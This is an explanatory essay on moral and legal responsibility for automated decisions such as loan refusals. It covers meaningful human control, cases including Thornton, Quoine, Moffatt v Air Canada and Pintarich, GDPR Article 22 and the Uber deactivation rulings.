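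If nobody takes responsibility, it may fall on whoever is nearest. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A moral crumple zone protects the system and its makers at the expense of a person who barely controls it. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) notes that this happens especially when a "human-in-the-loop" requirement amounts to rubber-stamping. A lender would create a moral crumple zone by having an employee sign 300 refusals a day without showing them the basis for the scores. The committee would still be responsible, because the employee has almost no control over the decisions. *Don't blame me* (2026) similarly argues that it would be unreasonable to hold an overseer morally responsible when the system leaves them one suitable option and one unsuitable one.

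### Tracking and tracing

A human presence is therefore not enough for control. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) propose two conditions that they consider necessary, though they don't claim that a system which meets both is morally good. They developed the conditions for autonomous weapons but also apply them to automated decisions based on machine learning.

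The **tracking** condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons, so that it would behave differently if either were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate a failure of tracking with a program that had learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. The program was detecting snow, which was in most of the wolf pictures, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

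The Sunday refusal failed in the same way. The lender wanted to know how heavily the applicant was borrowing, but the model responded to whether another bank had filled in a field. A harder case is an applicant with an accurate file and a 12% risk of default who will in fact repay. Nobody knows that yet, so the software can't respond to it. It does respond to the estimated risk, and it would start approving such people if the committee became willing to accept more risk. So the software tracks the lender's reasons well, but it doesn't track the applicant's at all, because how badly someone needs the loan has no effect on the decision.

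Whether that counts as a failure depends on whose reasons are relevant, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deliberately leave open. They accept that a system can serve bad goals while under meaningful human control. This helps a refused applicant, because a lender with meaningful control over a harsh system can't blame the software for the harshness.

The **tracing** condition extends the idea behind the drunk-driver example to systems that involve many people. At least one person who designs or uses the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may have legitimate moral reactions towards them because of those effects. In the military example, no one has both kinds of understanding. Programmers know a weapon's limits but assume commanders will make the moral decisions, while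 commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that this arguably leaves a responsibility gap, even though everyone meant well.

A lender can easily end up in that position. The developer's staff know that the model replaces a missing credit limit with the highest balance, but they consider lending policy the bank's business. The committee feels responsible for lending policy but has never heard of the replacement. This gap could arise even without machine learning, for example with a two-page scorecard. The lender can avoid it by insisting that someone on the committee learn how the model treats incomplete files. In earlier work that the paper draws on, Van den Hoven gives users a duty to check whether a system will let them do what they ought to do. The paper adds a duty for designers to make such checks possible.

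Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci later divided responsibility gaps into four types, which *Crisis Governance at the Joints* summarises. The two that matter most here are the culpability gap, where nobody can be blamed, and the active responsibility gap, where nobody is in a position to prevent the harm. Most of the debate is about culpability, but the active type may be more serious in lending, because unless the lender gives someone the job, nobody will look for applicants who were wrongly refused and would have repaid.

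### The rule and the refusal

Suppose the committee understands the model, its loss estimates are sound, and its cut-off is reasonable. It will still refuse hundreds of people who would have repaid, and one of them asks why.

In "Two Concepts of Rules" (1955), the philosopher John Rawls separates justifying a practice from justifying a particular action that falls under it. His main example is punishment. A certain man went to jail because he robbed a bank and a court found him guilty, but we have jails at all to protect everyone else. A judge gives the first kind of reason, which looks back at what the man did, while a legislator gives the second, which looks ahead to the effects of having the institution. A judge who jailed people whenever it seemed useful would be misusing the office.

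Lenders' letters usually explain a refusal as a judge would, by citing the rule, for example that the applicant scored 0.70 and the loan requires 0.75. That may be a good answer to why this applicant was refused, but it doesn't explain why a loan of that size requires 0.75. The people who wrote the rule can't defend themselves by saying they were only applying it. In a branch, an applicant could at least meet someone in the judge's role. When the decision is automated, only the people who wrote the rule, who are in the legislator's role, can give reasons, and applicants seldom get to speak to them.

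Rawls's distinction also protects lenders less than it seems to. He contrasts rules that define a practice with rules that only summarise how similar cases have usually turned out. The rules of baseball define the game, so a batter who asks for a fourth strike because it would be best on the whole has misunderstood what baseball is. A summary rule is only a guide, so people may always ask whether it gives the right answer in a particular case. A credit cut-off looks much more like a summary rule, because lending existed before it and would continue without it, and its purpose is to estimate which loans will be repaid. Unlike the batter, an applicant can sensibly object that the rule gives the wrong answer in their case.

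The lender can reply, often correctly, that exceptions cost money and that reviewers make errors too. But the lender is then defending its practice of allowing few exceptions, and has to justify that practice as a whole, including how it handles appeals. Whether a strict cut-off is acceptable may depend on whether applicants can easily correct their data.

### What the lender owes

Yeung objects that control-based theories of responsibility focus too much on the person who acted and too little on the people who were harmed. The applicant has still lost the flat even if the committee is blameless.

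Kiener uses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be appalling for the driver to call it bad luck and drive on, and the child's parents are entitled to hear from him what happened and that he took care. In Kiener's view, people must answer for a harm if they contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that type of harm, even if they fully met that obligation. Kiener calls this strict moral answerability. It differs from blame because a good answer can show that no blame is due.

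Most philosophers don't recognise this as a real form of moral responsibility. David Shoemaker, for example, holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgment, which excuses the lorry driver. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, apply Kiener's reply to people who set rules for AI agents. They argue that someone who couldn't foresee a particular harm may still have had an earlier chance to guard against harms of that type by writing good rules. Their account covers one person supervising AI agents, and they say it needs further work before it extends to institutions such as banks.

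This dispute hardly matters for wrongful refusals that a lender expects. Unlike the lorry driver, who didn't choose to harm anyone, the committee chose to accept a number of wrongful refusals in exchange for fewer defaults, and it would do so again. Shoemaker counts a harm as reflecting someone's judgment if they still endorse their reasons after causing it, so the committee seems answerable even on his stricter view.

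What the lender owes a refused applicant depends on how the refusal went wrong. Suppose the applicant's data was accurate and showed a 12% risk of default, but they would have repaid. The lender should explain the rule and the reason for it, and admit that it refused someone with an 88% chance of repaying because lending to them was slightly too expensive. It probably owes no money. An airline compensates passengers it leaves behind because it sold them a seat, but the lender promised this applicant nothing, and another lender may say yes. The lender does owe future applicants a regular check on whether the cut-off is still justified.

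The applicant with the missing credit limit has a stronger claim, because the lender refused someone who met the lender's standard. Kiener borrows the legal philosopher John Gardner's principle that if you fail to do what you had reason to do, that reason still applies, and you should do the next best thing. A parent who misses a promised trip to the beach should take the child the next day. Here the next best thing is to correct the file, decide again and offer the loan on Sunday's terms. Goetze would also have the lender apologize and repair the system, or replace it if nobody can explain its decisions. The repair matters because the same fault has probably lowered other people's scores, and most of them won't have complained.

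Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, calls for "counterfactual reparation", acknowledging and repairing the alternatives that a failed AI-mediated decision closed off. A new offer would achieve this if the flat is still for sale. If someone else has bought it, the applicant is still short of a deposit, and the moral arguments don't clearly settle who should pay. The lender may have relied on the report in good faith, and the other bank left the limit out. Both Baum and colleagues and the law treat compensation as a separate question from who must answer for the decision.

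## How courts attribute a machine's acts to the company that runs it

Software cannot be sued, so an applicant who has lost a deposit because of a mistaken refusal needs a person or company to claim against. Courts deal with this through attribution, which means treating a machine's output as the act of a particular person or company, whether or not anyone is morally to blame. Companies were contesting attribution long before AI, often by arguing that nobody on their staff had chosen what the machine did.

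### Ticket machines and insurance policies

In 1964 Francis Thornton drove to a new automatic car park in the City of London. A notice outside listed the charges and warned that cars were parked "at owner's risk". There was no attendant. As he drove up, a light turned green and a machine pushed out a ticket. Small print on the ticket referred to conditions displayed inside, one of which excluded liability for injuries to customers. Thornton was severely injured in an accident when he came back for his car, and a judge found him and the company equally at fault.

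In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking Ltd* (1970), the parking company accepted its share of the fault but argued that Thornton had agreed to exclude its liability by taking the ticket. The England and Wales Court of Appeal rejected this argument. In older cases about railway tickets, courts had treated the ticket as an offer, which the passenger accepted by keeping it. Lord Denning called this a fiction even with a human clerk, since anyone who stopped to read the conditions would miss the train. With a machine, he said, the customer can't refuse the ticket or get his money back. On Denning's analysis, the owner makes an offer by presenting the machine as ready to take money, on the terms displayed at or near it. The customer accepts by paying, or in this case by driving up to the light, so a ticket issued afterwards can't add new terms.

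The other two judges also found for Thornton but left open exactly when the contract was made. In Denning's view, a company can make a contract with nobody present because it acts when it sets up the machine. English courts still hear similar disputes. In February 2026 Judge Walsh heard an appeal, *Vehicle Control Services Ltd v Moroslaw Ozog* (2026), about when a motorist makes a contract by driving past a sign onto private land.

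In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal describes how the English High Court applied the idea to insurance in 2007. Brokers entered a customer's details into software, which calculated quotes from criteria the insurers had agreed to, checked whether the risk was acceptable and issued the policy. The High Court compared the software to Thornton's machine and held that an insurer was bound by the policy even if it didn't yet know the policy existed, because it had invited brokers to make contracts this way.

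An insurer had already tried to avoid covering a driver whose policy its computer had reinstated, in *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Alfred E. Bockhorst* (US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit, 1972). Bockhorst, a driver in Kansas, let his car insurance lapse in August 1969. At 12:45 a.m. on 4 October he had an accident that killed a pedestrian. Later that morning he mailed a cheque for a new premium and told State Farm's local agent what had happened. The agent forwarded the cheque to the regional office without mentioning the accident or when the payment had arrived. By Monday 6 October a claims adjuster and superintendent also knew about the accident. The computer had no record of it and automatically reinstated the policy from 12:01 a.m. on 4 October, 44 minutes before the accident. State Farm mailed the reinstatement notice on 10 October and didn't tell Bockhorst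 until 18 November that he wasn't covered.

State Farm argued that nobody can insure against an accident that has already happened. It also denied waiving its right to refuse cover. Under Kansas law, a waiver requires someone who knows all the facts to give up a right intentionally, and State Farm blamed the reinstatement on the unavoidable workings of a computer. The court rejected both arguments. Bockhorst had hidden nothing, and an insurer that knows about a loss may choose to cover it. Several employees did know, and "one hand of the company must be charged with what the other hand knows". The court added that when a computer fails to think as a person would, "it is man's fault". State Farm could have avoided the reinstatement, because the payment would never have gone into the computer if the agent had mentioned the accident.

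The remark about man's fault is broader than the decision. State Farm lost because its staff knew about the accident and still let the notice go out. If nobody at the company had known, the court would have needed a different reason to hold it to the policy. The court also pooled the company's knowledge, which could help a refused applicant. If a lender's data team knows that missing credit limits lower people's scores, the lender can't easily argue that its credit committee didn't know.

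### The programmer's-knowledge test

In *Quoine*, both sides of the contract were automated. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and did about 98% of the market-making on it, placing buy and sell orders so that others could trade. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update its own pricing program. The program could no longer read prices from other exchanges, so it stopped placing orders, and its existing orders gradually ran out. On 19 April Quoine's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed the currency Ethereum no longer had enough collateral. It automatically bought Ethereum for them at the best price available.

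That price came from B2C2, a trading firm. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed its software to quote 10 Bitcoin per unit of Ethereum when there were too few orders to calculate a better price. The market price was about 0.04 Bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold Ethereum worth roughly 12 Bitcoin for 3,092 Bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued for breach of contract because Quoine's terms made completed orders irreversible.

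Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake, which allows a court to release a party from a contract if that party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knew it. In Singapore it may be enough that the other side should have known, provided it also acted unconscionably. Quoine argued that the buyers believed they were paying close to the market price, and that Boonen had chosen his fallback price to profit from other people's errors.

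Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades while they were happening, so the trial judge asked what Boonen had known when he wrote the program. The Singapore Court of Appeal agreed, by four judges to one, but also considered what he knew from then until each contract was made. Otherwise a firm could discover a mistake, leave its program running to exploit it, and plead its earlier ignorance. The majority asked whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would accept the offer, and whether he was trying to take advantage of that.

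The majority answered no, because Boonen had added the price partly to keep the software running when orders were scarce and partly to protect B2C2 in extreme conditions, and he thought a trade at that price unlikely. The majority also held that the buyers were mistaken about whether the exchange would work properly, not about a term of the contract, and B2C2 won its contract claim.

The academics Low and Mik objected that it is unrealistic to say a programmer knew of a mistake that had not yet happened. The majority replied that the programmer need only have known about the type of mistake. A credit committee that expects its cut-off to exclude good payers would meet that standard.

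Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have let Quoine undo the trades. He thought the majority's test was almost impossible to meet, because it required the programmer either to foresee the particular trades or to know that any trade at that price would be a mistake. Mance called computers "outworkers, not overlords" and would instead ask what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. Boonen had more or less answered that question at 6:15 the next morning, when he sent Quoine an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown". Undoing the trades would have been easy, and nobody had argued that it would harm third parties.

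The majority replied that the email showed only what Boonen knew afterwards, and that traders who choose to deal through algorithms give up the chance to review the terms before they are bound. This is a good answer between professional trading firms, but it is much less convincing for a consumer, who usually has no say in whether the company automates its side. Mance's test would suit a refused applicant better, because a court could ask whether any competent loan officer who saw the file would have realised that something had gone wrong. But a refusal creates no contract to undo, so an applicant could use either test only by analogy.

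### When nobody wrote the answer

The majority stressed that B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning that it always gave the same output for the same input. It also meant that the program did only what Boonen had programmed it to do and could not develop its own responses. These two properties usually go together in hand-written software, but not in learned models. A neural network that a lender has trained and then frozen can give the same applicant the same score every time, even though nobody chose that score.

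This makes the programmer's-knowledge test harder to apply. Boonen typed in the number 10, so the court could ask him why. If a credit model gives low scores to people who are paid weekly, its developer may only be able to say that the pattern fit the past data. There may also be no single programmer to ask. Boonen designed almost all of B2C2's software himself, but several groups usually shape a lender's system. A court could pool what they know, as the Tenth Circuit did with State Farm's employees, but that is harder if some of them work for a vendor.

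The trial judge in *Quoine* expected the law to develop, particularly for AI that could be said to have "a mind of its own". *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*, an article on mistake in Singapore law, discusses whose mental state counts when such a system makes a contract with no human involved.

The part of the test that covers the period after programming should still work for learned models. A court can ask what the company found out from testing, complaints and monitoring, and whether it kept using the model anyway. This could reward companies for not looking, though the Singapore Court of Appeal partly guards against that by treating wilful blindness as actual knowledge. A company that never thought to check is in a better position, unless a reasonable company would have known of the problem.

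### An airline and its chatbot

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page where the airline ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets there and back and applied for the reduction within a week. Air Canada admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but refused to pay.

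Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean, in his words rather than the airline's, that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He called this "a remarkable submission" and rejected it, because the chatbot was just a part of Air Canada's website and the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

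Air Canada also pointed out that the correct policy was one click away. Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. The airline also said its contract terms protected it, but it never produced them. Rivers found that Air Canada had negligently misrepresented its policy and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

Rivers automatically attributed the chatbot's words to Air Canada, but to establish liability, Moffatt also had to prove the usual elements of negligence, including carelessness, and show that it was reasonable to rely on the chatbot. A company that could prove it had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have a better defence than Air Canada, which told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked. Because the tribunal lacked that information, its ruling doesn't depend on any particular technology. Sookman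 (2024), in *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot*, describes the ruling as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* is a weak precedent. Hedley (2024), introducing it to a mailing list for private law specialists, called it a "low-level decision" that analysed the problem rather superficially, but expected many similar cases to follow. An employee represented the airline, Moffatt had no lawyer, and the main argument took up a single paragraph.

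Thornton, Bockhorst and Moffatt were all customers of companies that wanted to avoid the consequences of what their machines had done. Someone whose loan application is refused can use the same reasoning to show that the refusal was the lender's act. But the applicant must also show a legal wrong, and lenders generally have no duty to lend. A misleading statement can be a legal wrong. Suppose the lender's chatbot had told the Sunday applicant that a score of 0.60 was enough for any loan, and the applicant had relied on this and paid a deposit on a flat. On the reasoning in *Moffatt*, the lender could owe the applicant the lost deposit even though it had no duty to make the loan.

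### A letter with no decision behind it

A public authority had more success in disowning a computer's output in the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.157 million, including roughly A$335,000 in interest. In November 2014 his accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. A tax officer named Celantano discussed the debt with both of them, then typed some details into a template for bulk letters. The computer generated a letter, and the office sent it before Celantano had read it.

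The letter thanked Pintarich for his promise to pay and said, "We agree to accept a lump sum payment of $839,115.43," which it described as including interest. Pintarich paid the full sum by the deadline. The office later treated most of the interest as still owing, and in May 2016 it formally agreed to cancel only a very small part. Pintarich argued that the office had already used its power to cancel the interest when it sent the letter, and couldn't use that power again.

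All three appeal judges read the letter as Pintarich had, as an agreement to take the lump sum in full settlement of the tax and interest, but he still lost. AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains that the two judges in the majority held that a valid decision needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward sign of that conclusion. The letter was an outward sign, but nobody had gone through the mental process. Celantano testified that he hadn't decided anything about the interest and didn't know the letter would mention it. He also believed, wrongly, that he had no authority to cancel so much.

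Justice Kerr dissented. He accepted that decisions generally involve both elements, but pointed out that a person can decide something without explicitly thinking about it, and that a decision can differ from what its maker intended. Judges, for example, have a "slip rule" that lets them correct accidental errors in their own decisions. Kerr also thought the majority had stretched its main precedent, which was about when a refugee tribunal had finished deciding. Nobody in that case doubted that the tribunal had thought about the matter. The tax office could have argued that its decision was invalid because it was made by mistake, but it chose not to. Kerr would have allowed the appeal because nothing in the letter should have warned Pintarich that there was no decision behind it.

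Kerr seems right about the practical problem, because the recipient of a letter can see the outward sign but can't check whether anyone went through the mental process. Harwood Andrews' *Automated processes*, a law firm's note on the case, warns that taxpayers may not always be able to rely on letters from the tax office that appear to convey a decision. A person who is refused something automatically could also have trouble challenging the refusal, because courts that review government action usually need a decision to review, and an authority might argue that there wasn't one. The person could presumably ask for a real decision, but would have lost time.

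How far this goes depends on whose thinking the court counts. If it accepts the earlier reasoning of the people who wrote the rules, much as the Singapore Court of Appeal looked to the programmer, then a system that works as its designers intended issues decisions. Only accidents like Pintarich's letter would not be decisions. But accidental letters look exactly like intended ones, so people would still not know which they could rely on.

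A private lender would find the tax office's argument harder to use. Australian contract law, like English law, generally goes by what a party's words and conduct reasonably conveyed, not what the party privately meant. A bank that sent the letter Pintarich received would struggle to deny that it had agreed to take the lower sum. He might still lose, because a promise to accept less than the full debt usually isn't binding unless the debtor gives something in return.

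### The European Law Institute's operator principle

A simpler approach is to attribute the output first and deal with mistakes afterwards. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell (2022) proposes this in *Guiding Principles for Automated Decision-Making in the EU*, a paper for the European Law Institute, an independent body that recommends legal reforms. Under the paper's third principle, an automated decision belongs to the operator, meaning whoever controls the system's risks and also benefits from running it in the course of a business or profession. The operator can't disown the decision on the grounds that a machine made it, or that another company wrote the software or supplied the data.

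Unlike the court cases, the paper deals directly with refusals. In one example, an insurer's app asks a customer about their health, calculates a premium, and accepts or rejects the application. Either way, the decision is the insurer's. If the system malfunctioned, the operator may try to prove that it took proper care and that the decision resulted from an excusable mistake. The operator has to produce the evidence, which makes sense because a consumer can't inspect the system. Under a separate principle, the operator bears the risk of any harm the system causes, even when it works as intended.

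This approach would treat the letter in Pintarich as the tax office's decision unless the office could show a good enough reason to undo it. That might be difficult, because nobody had read the letter before the office sent it. The principles can cover public authorities, although special rules for public services take priority. They are recommendations, not law, but the idea behind them dates back at least to a 1996 United Nations model law, which attributed an electronic message to a sender whose system was programmed to send it automatically.

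The European Law Institute's interim report *EU Consumer Law and Automated Decision-Making (ADM)* (2023) applies attribution to consumers who use a digital assistant to shop or make contracts for them. It starts from the position that whatever the assistant does counts as the consumer's own act. Suppose the Sunday applicant had been happy to borrow 50,000, but an assistant filled in 60,000. The lender could treat the higher amount as the applicant's request, and its refusal would result from the assistant's choice.

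This is harsher on consumers than the operator principle is on companies, because consumers usually know less about the software and have less control over it. The institute would require assistants to have settings that consumers can see and change, so that consumers keep ultimate control. Traders would still owe consumers who use assistants everything that consumer law normally requires, and couldn't ban assistants without good reason. The institute sees two possible remedies when an assistant does something that neither the consumer nor the assistant's provider expected. National contract law might undo the contract the assistant made, or the consumer could seek redress from the provider.

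## How the law tells a human decision from an automated one

A court would probably treat an automated loan refusal as the lender's act, even if nobody at the lender knew about it. Under data protection law, it also matters whether a person took part in the refusal. If nobody did, the applicant may have extra rights, such as the right to have a human reconsider the case. A lender can avoid those obligations by showing that a person was involved, and it could most obviously point to its credit committee, whose members chose the cut-off.

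### From a French law to Article 22

The European rule began with the French data protection law of 6 January 1978, which covered decisions that involve assessing a person's behaviour. Courts could not base such a decision on an automated profile at all, and public authorities and private companies could not base one on a profile alone.

In *Explaining automated decision-making*, Rijo (2026) traces the idea from there to the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive. Article 15 created a general right not to be subject to automated individual decisions. The right applied only to processing meant to evaluate something about the person, such as their creditworthiness or their performance at work.

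The GDPR replaced the directive and has applied since 25 May 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing, including profiling" that affect them legally or in a similarly serious way. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. The word "including" means that the article can also cover automated decisions made without profiling. In their joint guidelines of 2017, the EU data protection authorities gave the example of a speeding fine based purely on evidence from a speed camera.

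The authorities also read Article 22 as a prohibition, although its wording describes a right. A company would therefore break the law by making such a decision without a valid exception, even if the person never objected. This reading helps people like the Sunday applicant, who could not know whether anyone had looked at the file. The exceptions cover some contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises.

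### Decision, automation and effect

Article 22 applies only to a decision, only if it is solely automated, and only if its effects are serious enough.

Loan refusals easily meet the condition about effects. The GDPR's preamble lists the "automatic refusal of an online credit application" as an example. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives more examples. Freezing a bank account on suspicion of fraud may be a significant decision, and so may denying someone insurance. Recommending a video usually isn't. The same decision can also be trivial for one customer and serious for another. The ICO tells companies that can't confidently tell these customers apart to protect all of them.

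The ICO interprets "decision" broadly to include any conclusion reached after consideration or analysis that may influence what someone does or affect a person's rights. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, that a credit score can itself be a decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

Most of the arguments are about the word "solely", because every automated refusal involves people somewhere. Under the ICO's guidance, a decision can still be solely automated if a person typed in the data, so an employee who copies an application form into the lender's system doesn't count as taking part in the refusal. People who review the software's output and people who write its rules are harder to classify.

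### More than a token gesture

The EU guidelines require a reviewer's involvement to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) summarises the regulators' advice that reviewers should check a recommendation rather than "routinely" apply it. Refusals that an employee signs off without checking would therefore still count as solely automated.

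The ICO's draft has a more detailed list. The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point when doing so can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have enough training to understand how the system works and where it fails
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

For a decision about a person to count as human, the ICO expects someone to review that particular case. A lender can't meet this standard by checking one file in fifty, because nobody has looked at the other 49. The review must also happen before the decision takes effect. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank's software decides whether to offer customers a higher credit limit, and staff look at a case only if the customer challenges the result. That decision is solely automated, however good the later review is. In another, an attendance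 system flags an employee who keeps arriving late, but a human makes the decision because an HR manager reviews the data before issuing a warning.

Meaningful review does not require the reviewer to disagree with the software. Token review is hard to detect from outcomes alone, because a careful reviewer may accept all 100 recommendations from a good model, and someone who isn't reviewing the files at all may overturn every tenth refusal at random. A regulator or court therefore needs some record of what the reviewer did, and the ICO asks companies to keep one. Its *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

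### Four drivers in Amsterdam

The best-known dispute about token review concerns Uber drivers. They are not consumers, but Article 22 protects them in the same way as consumers. Uber told four drivers that it was deactivating their accounts for fraud and that its decision was final. Only one of the messages explained what the driver had supposedly done.

BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account of the case, describes Uber's defence. Uber's software used dozens of rules to look for signs of fraud, but Uber said that two members of its risk team then made the decision. Under internal protocols, they had to consider other facts as well as the software's findings. According to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the proceedings in the lower court, the two employees had to agree. The lower court accepted that people had made the decisions.

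On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed about three of the four drivers. Uber had not explained how its employees influenced those decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers or asked for their side of the story. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports the court's view that Uber had failed to show that its team in Kraków did much more than perform "a purely symbolic act". The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before deactivating his account, which made it plausible that a person had really been involved.

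In the other three cases, the court found that Uber hadn't proved the employees had done enough, not that they had done nothing. Article 22 doesn't require an interview. A loan reviewer could study a file carefully without phoning the applicant, but might find it harder to prove afterwards that the review was careful.

The split result also shows that one system can produce both human and automated decisions. All four drivers faced the same company, software and protocols, but the results depended on what had happened in each person's case. A lender therefore can't prove that a particular refusal was a human decision just by showing that its procedures provide for human review.

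The Court of Appeal ordered Uber to give the three drivers information about the decisions. Uber didn't fully comply, and in October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Netherlands*, 2023). On the day of its original order, the Court of Appeal also ruled on how Uber and a rival, Ola, used software for tasks such as allocating rides. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch commentary on the three rulings, Metikoš (2023) notes that the court largely granted the drivers' requests for information about the algorithms.

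### The €825 million fine

In a separate case against Uber, involving many more drivers, a regulator found that no human had taken part at all. In 2020, France's data protection authority received a complaint from 171 French drivers through a human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme. The Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), took over the investigation because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands.

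The case covered incidents between 2018 and 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's system automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. If the ratings stayed low, it permanently deactivated their accounts. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were inactive. *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French authority CNIL, reports that the Dutch authority (AP) found a "complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process". The AP also found that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about the automated decisions.

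The AP announced a fine of €824,990,000 on 21 August 2026. PPC Land, a news site, calculates that this was about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025. The legal maximum is 4%.

Uber disputes both the findings and the size of the fine. In *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Sterling reports Uber's claims that suspensions for suspected fraud, such as taking detours to inflate fares, were usually brief, and that a human reviewed these cases before any permanent deactivation. Uber denied ever automating permanent deactivations, including those for low ratings. It also said that drivers could dispute suspensions, and that it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

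If people did review every permanent deactivation, the AP got an important fact wrong. But a review before permanent deactivation doesn't mean a human was involved in the earlier suspension, and a driver who successfully disputes a suspension has already lost some income. The AP's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said a human should have looked at the decisions first. The figure of 126 is relevant to whether the fine is proportionate, but it leaves out the temporary suspensions and covers only one of the years in question.

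Uber has appealed, and a court could still reduce or annul the fine. The EDPB reported on 8 October 2026 that there was no final court decision and that Uber had stopped the violations. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis which found that courts had annulled, or companies were still challenging, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by then.

### Whether writing the rule counts

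People at Uber must have decided which driving patterns looked suspicious and which ratings were too low. The AP still found no human intervention, so it evidently didn't count those choices. But Uber's public defence relied on its reviewers, not on the people who set the rules, so the appeal may never directly test whether setting the rules counts as human intervention.

A lender could argue from the wording of Article 22 that a refusal isn't based "solely" on automated processing, because it also rests on the committee's policy. The ICO's older guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?*, would have supported this argument. It defined a solely automated process as one that excludes "any human influence on the outcome", and a committee that sets a cut-off influences every outcome.

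But people choose the rules or objectives of every automated system, so if those choices counted as human involvement in a decision, Article 22 would apply to almost nothing. It would not even apply to the GDPR's own example, the automatic refusal of an online credit application, because lenders set the cut-offs. The article also gives people a right to human intervention in some automated decisions, which would make little sense if choosing the rules beforehand already provided it.

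The UK's wording has been clearer since 5 February 2026, when Article 22A of its version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the GDPR, began defining a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The phrase "in the taking of" ties the involvement to a particular decision. A committee that adopted a threshold in March was therefore making policy rather than taking a decision about someone who applied in June.

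Under Article 22A, anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must also consider how far the decision relied on profiling. The ICO says profiling is often complex, which makes it hard for a reviewer to explain or challenge the result. If Parliament approves, ministers can make regulations that set out what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement in particular kinds of case.

The same reform made most solely automated decisions lawful in the UK if companies provide safeguards. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* quotes the ICO describing the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". A UK lender that loses the argument about its committee can therefore usually keep using the software if it offers those safeguards.

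Under the ICO's draft guidance, "merely designing or building an automated system" does not count as meaningful involvement, because design happens long before any decision about a person and can't directly influence a specific outcome.

The conclusion seems right, though the reason is only partly convincing. The committee's rule did settle the Sunday refusal in advance, but the committee didn't consider the applicant. It couldn't notice that a credit limit was missing from the file or hear an explanation for it. A human reviewer is supposed to do both, and setting a rule in advance can't replace that, however precisely the rule fixes the outcome.

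### The payment-card exception

The same draft contains an exception that could help people who set the rules. The ICO writes that a decision must involve some evaluation of personal information, "not just applying a rule that a human has already set". Its example is a business that decides in advance which payment cards to accept. When the system rejects a card, it is only applying the rule, and the ICO regards the decision as the human's.

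The exception doesn't cover the Sunday refusal, because the score evaluated the applicant. In a similar example from the ICO, a lettings platform makes a decision when it analyses people's rental history and payment behaviour and then allows or prevents a lease.

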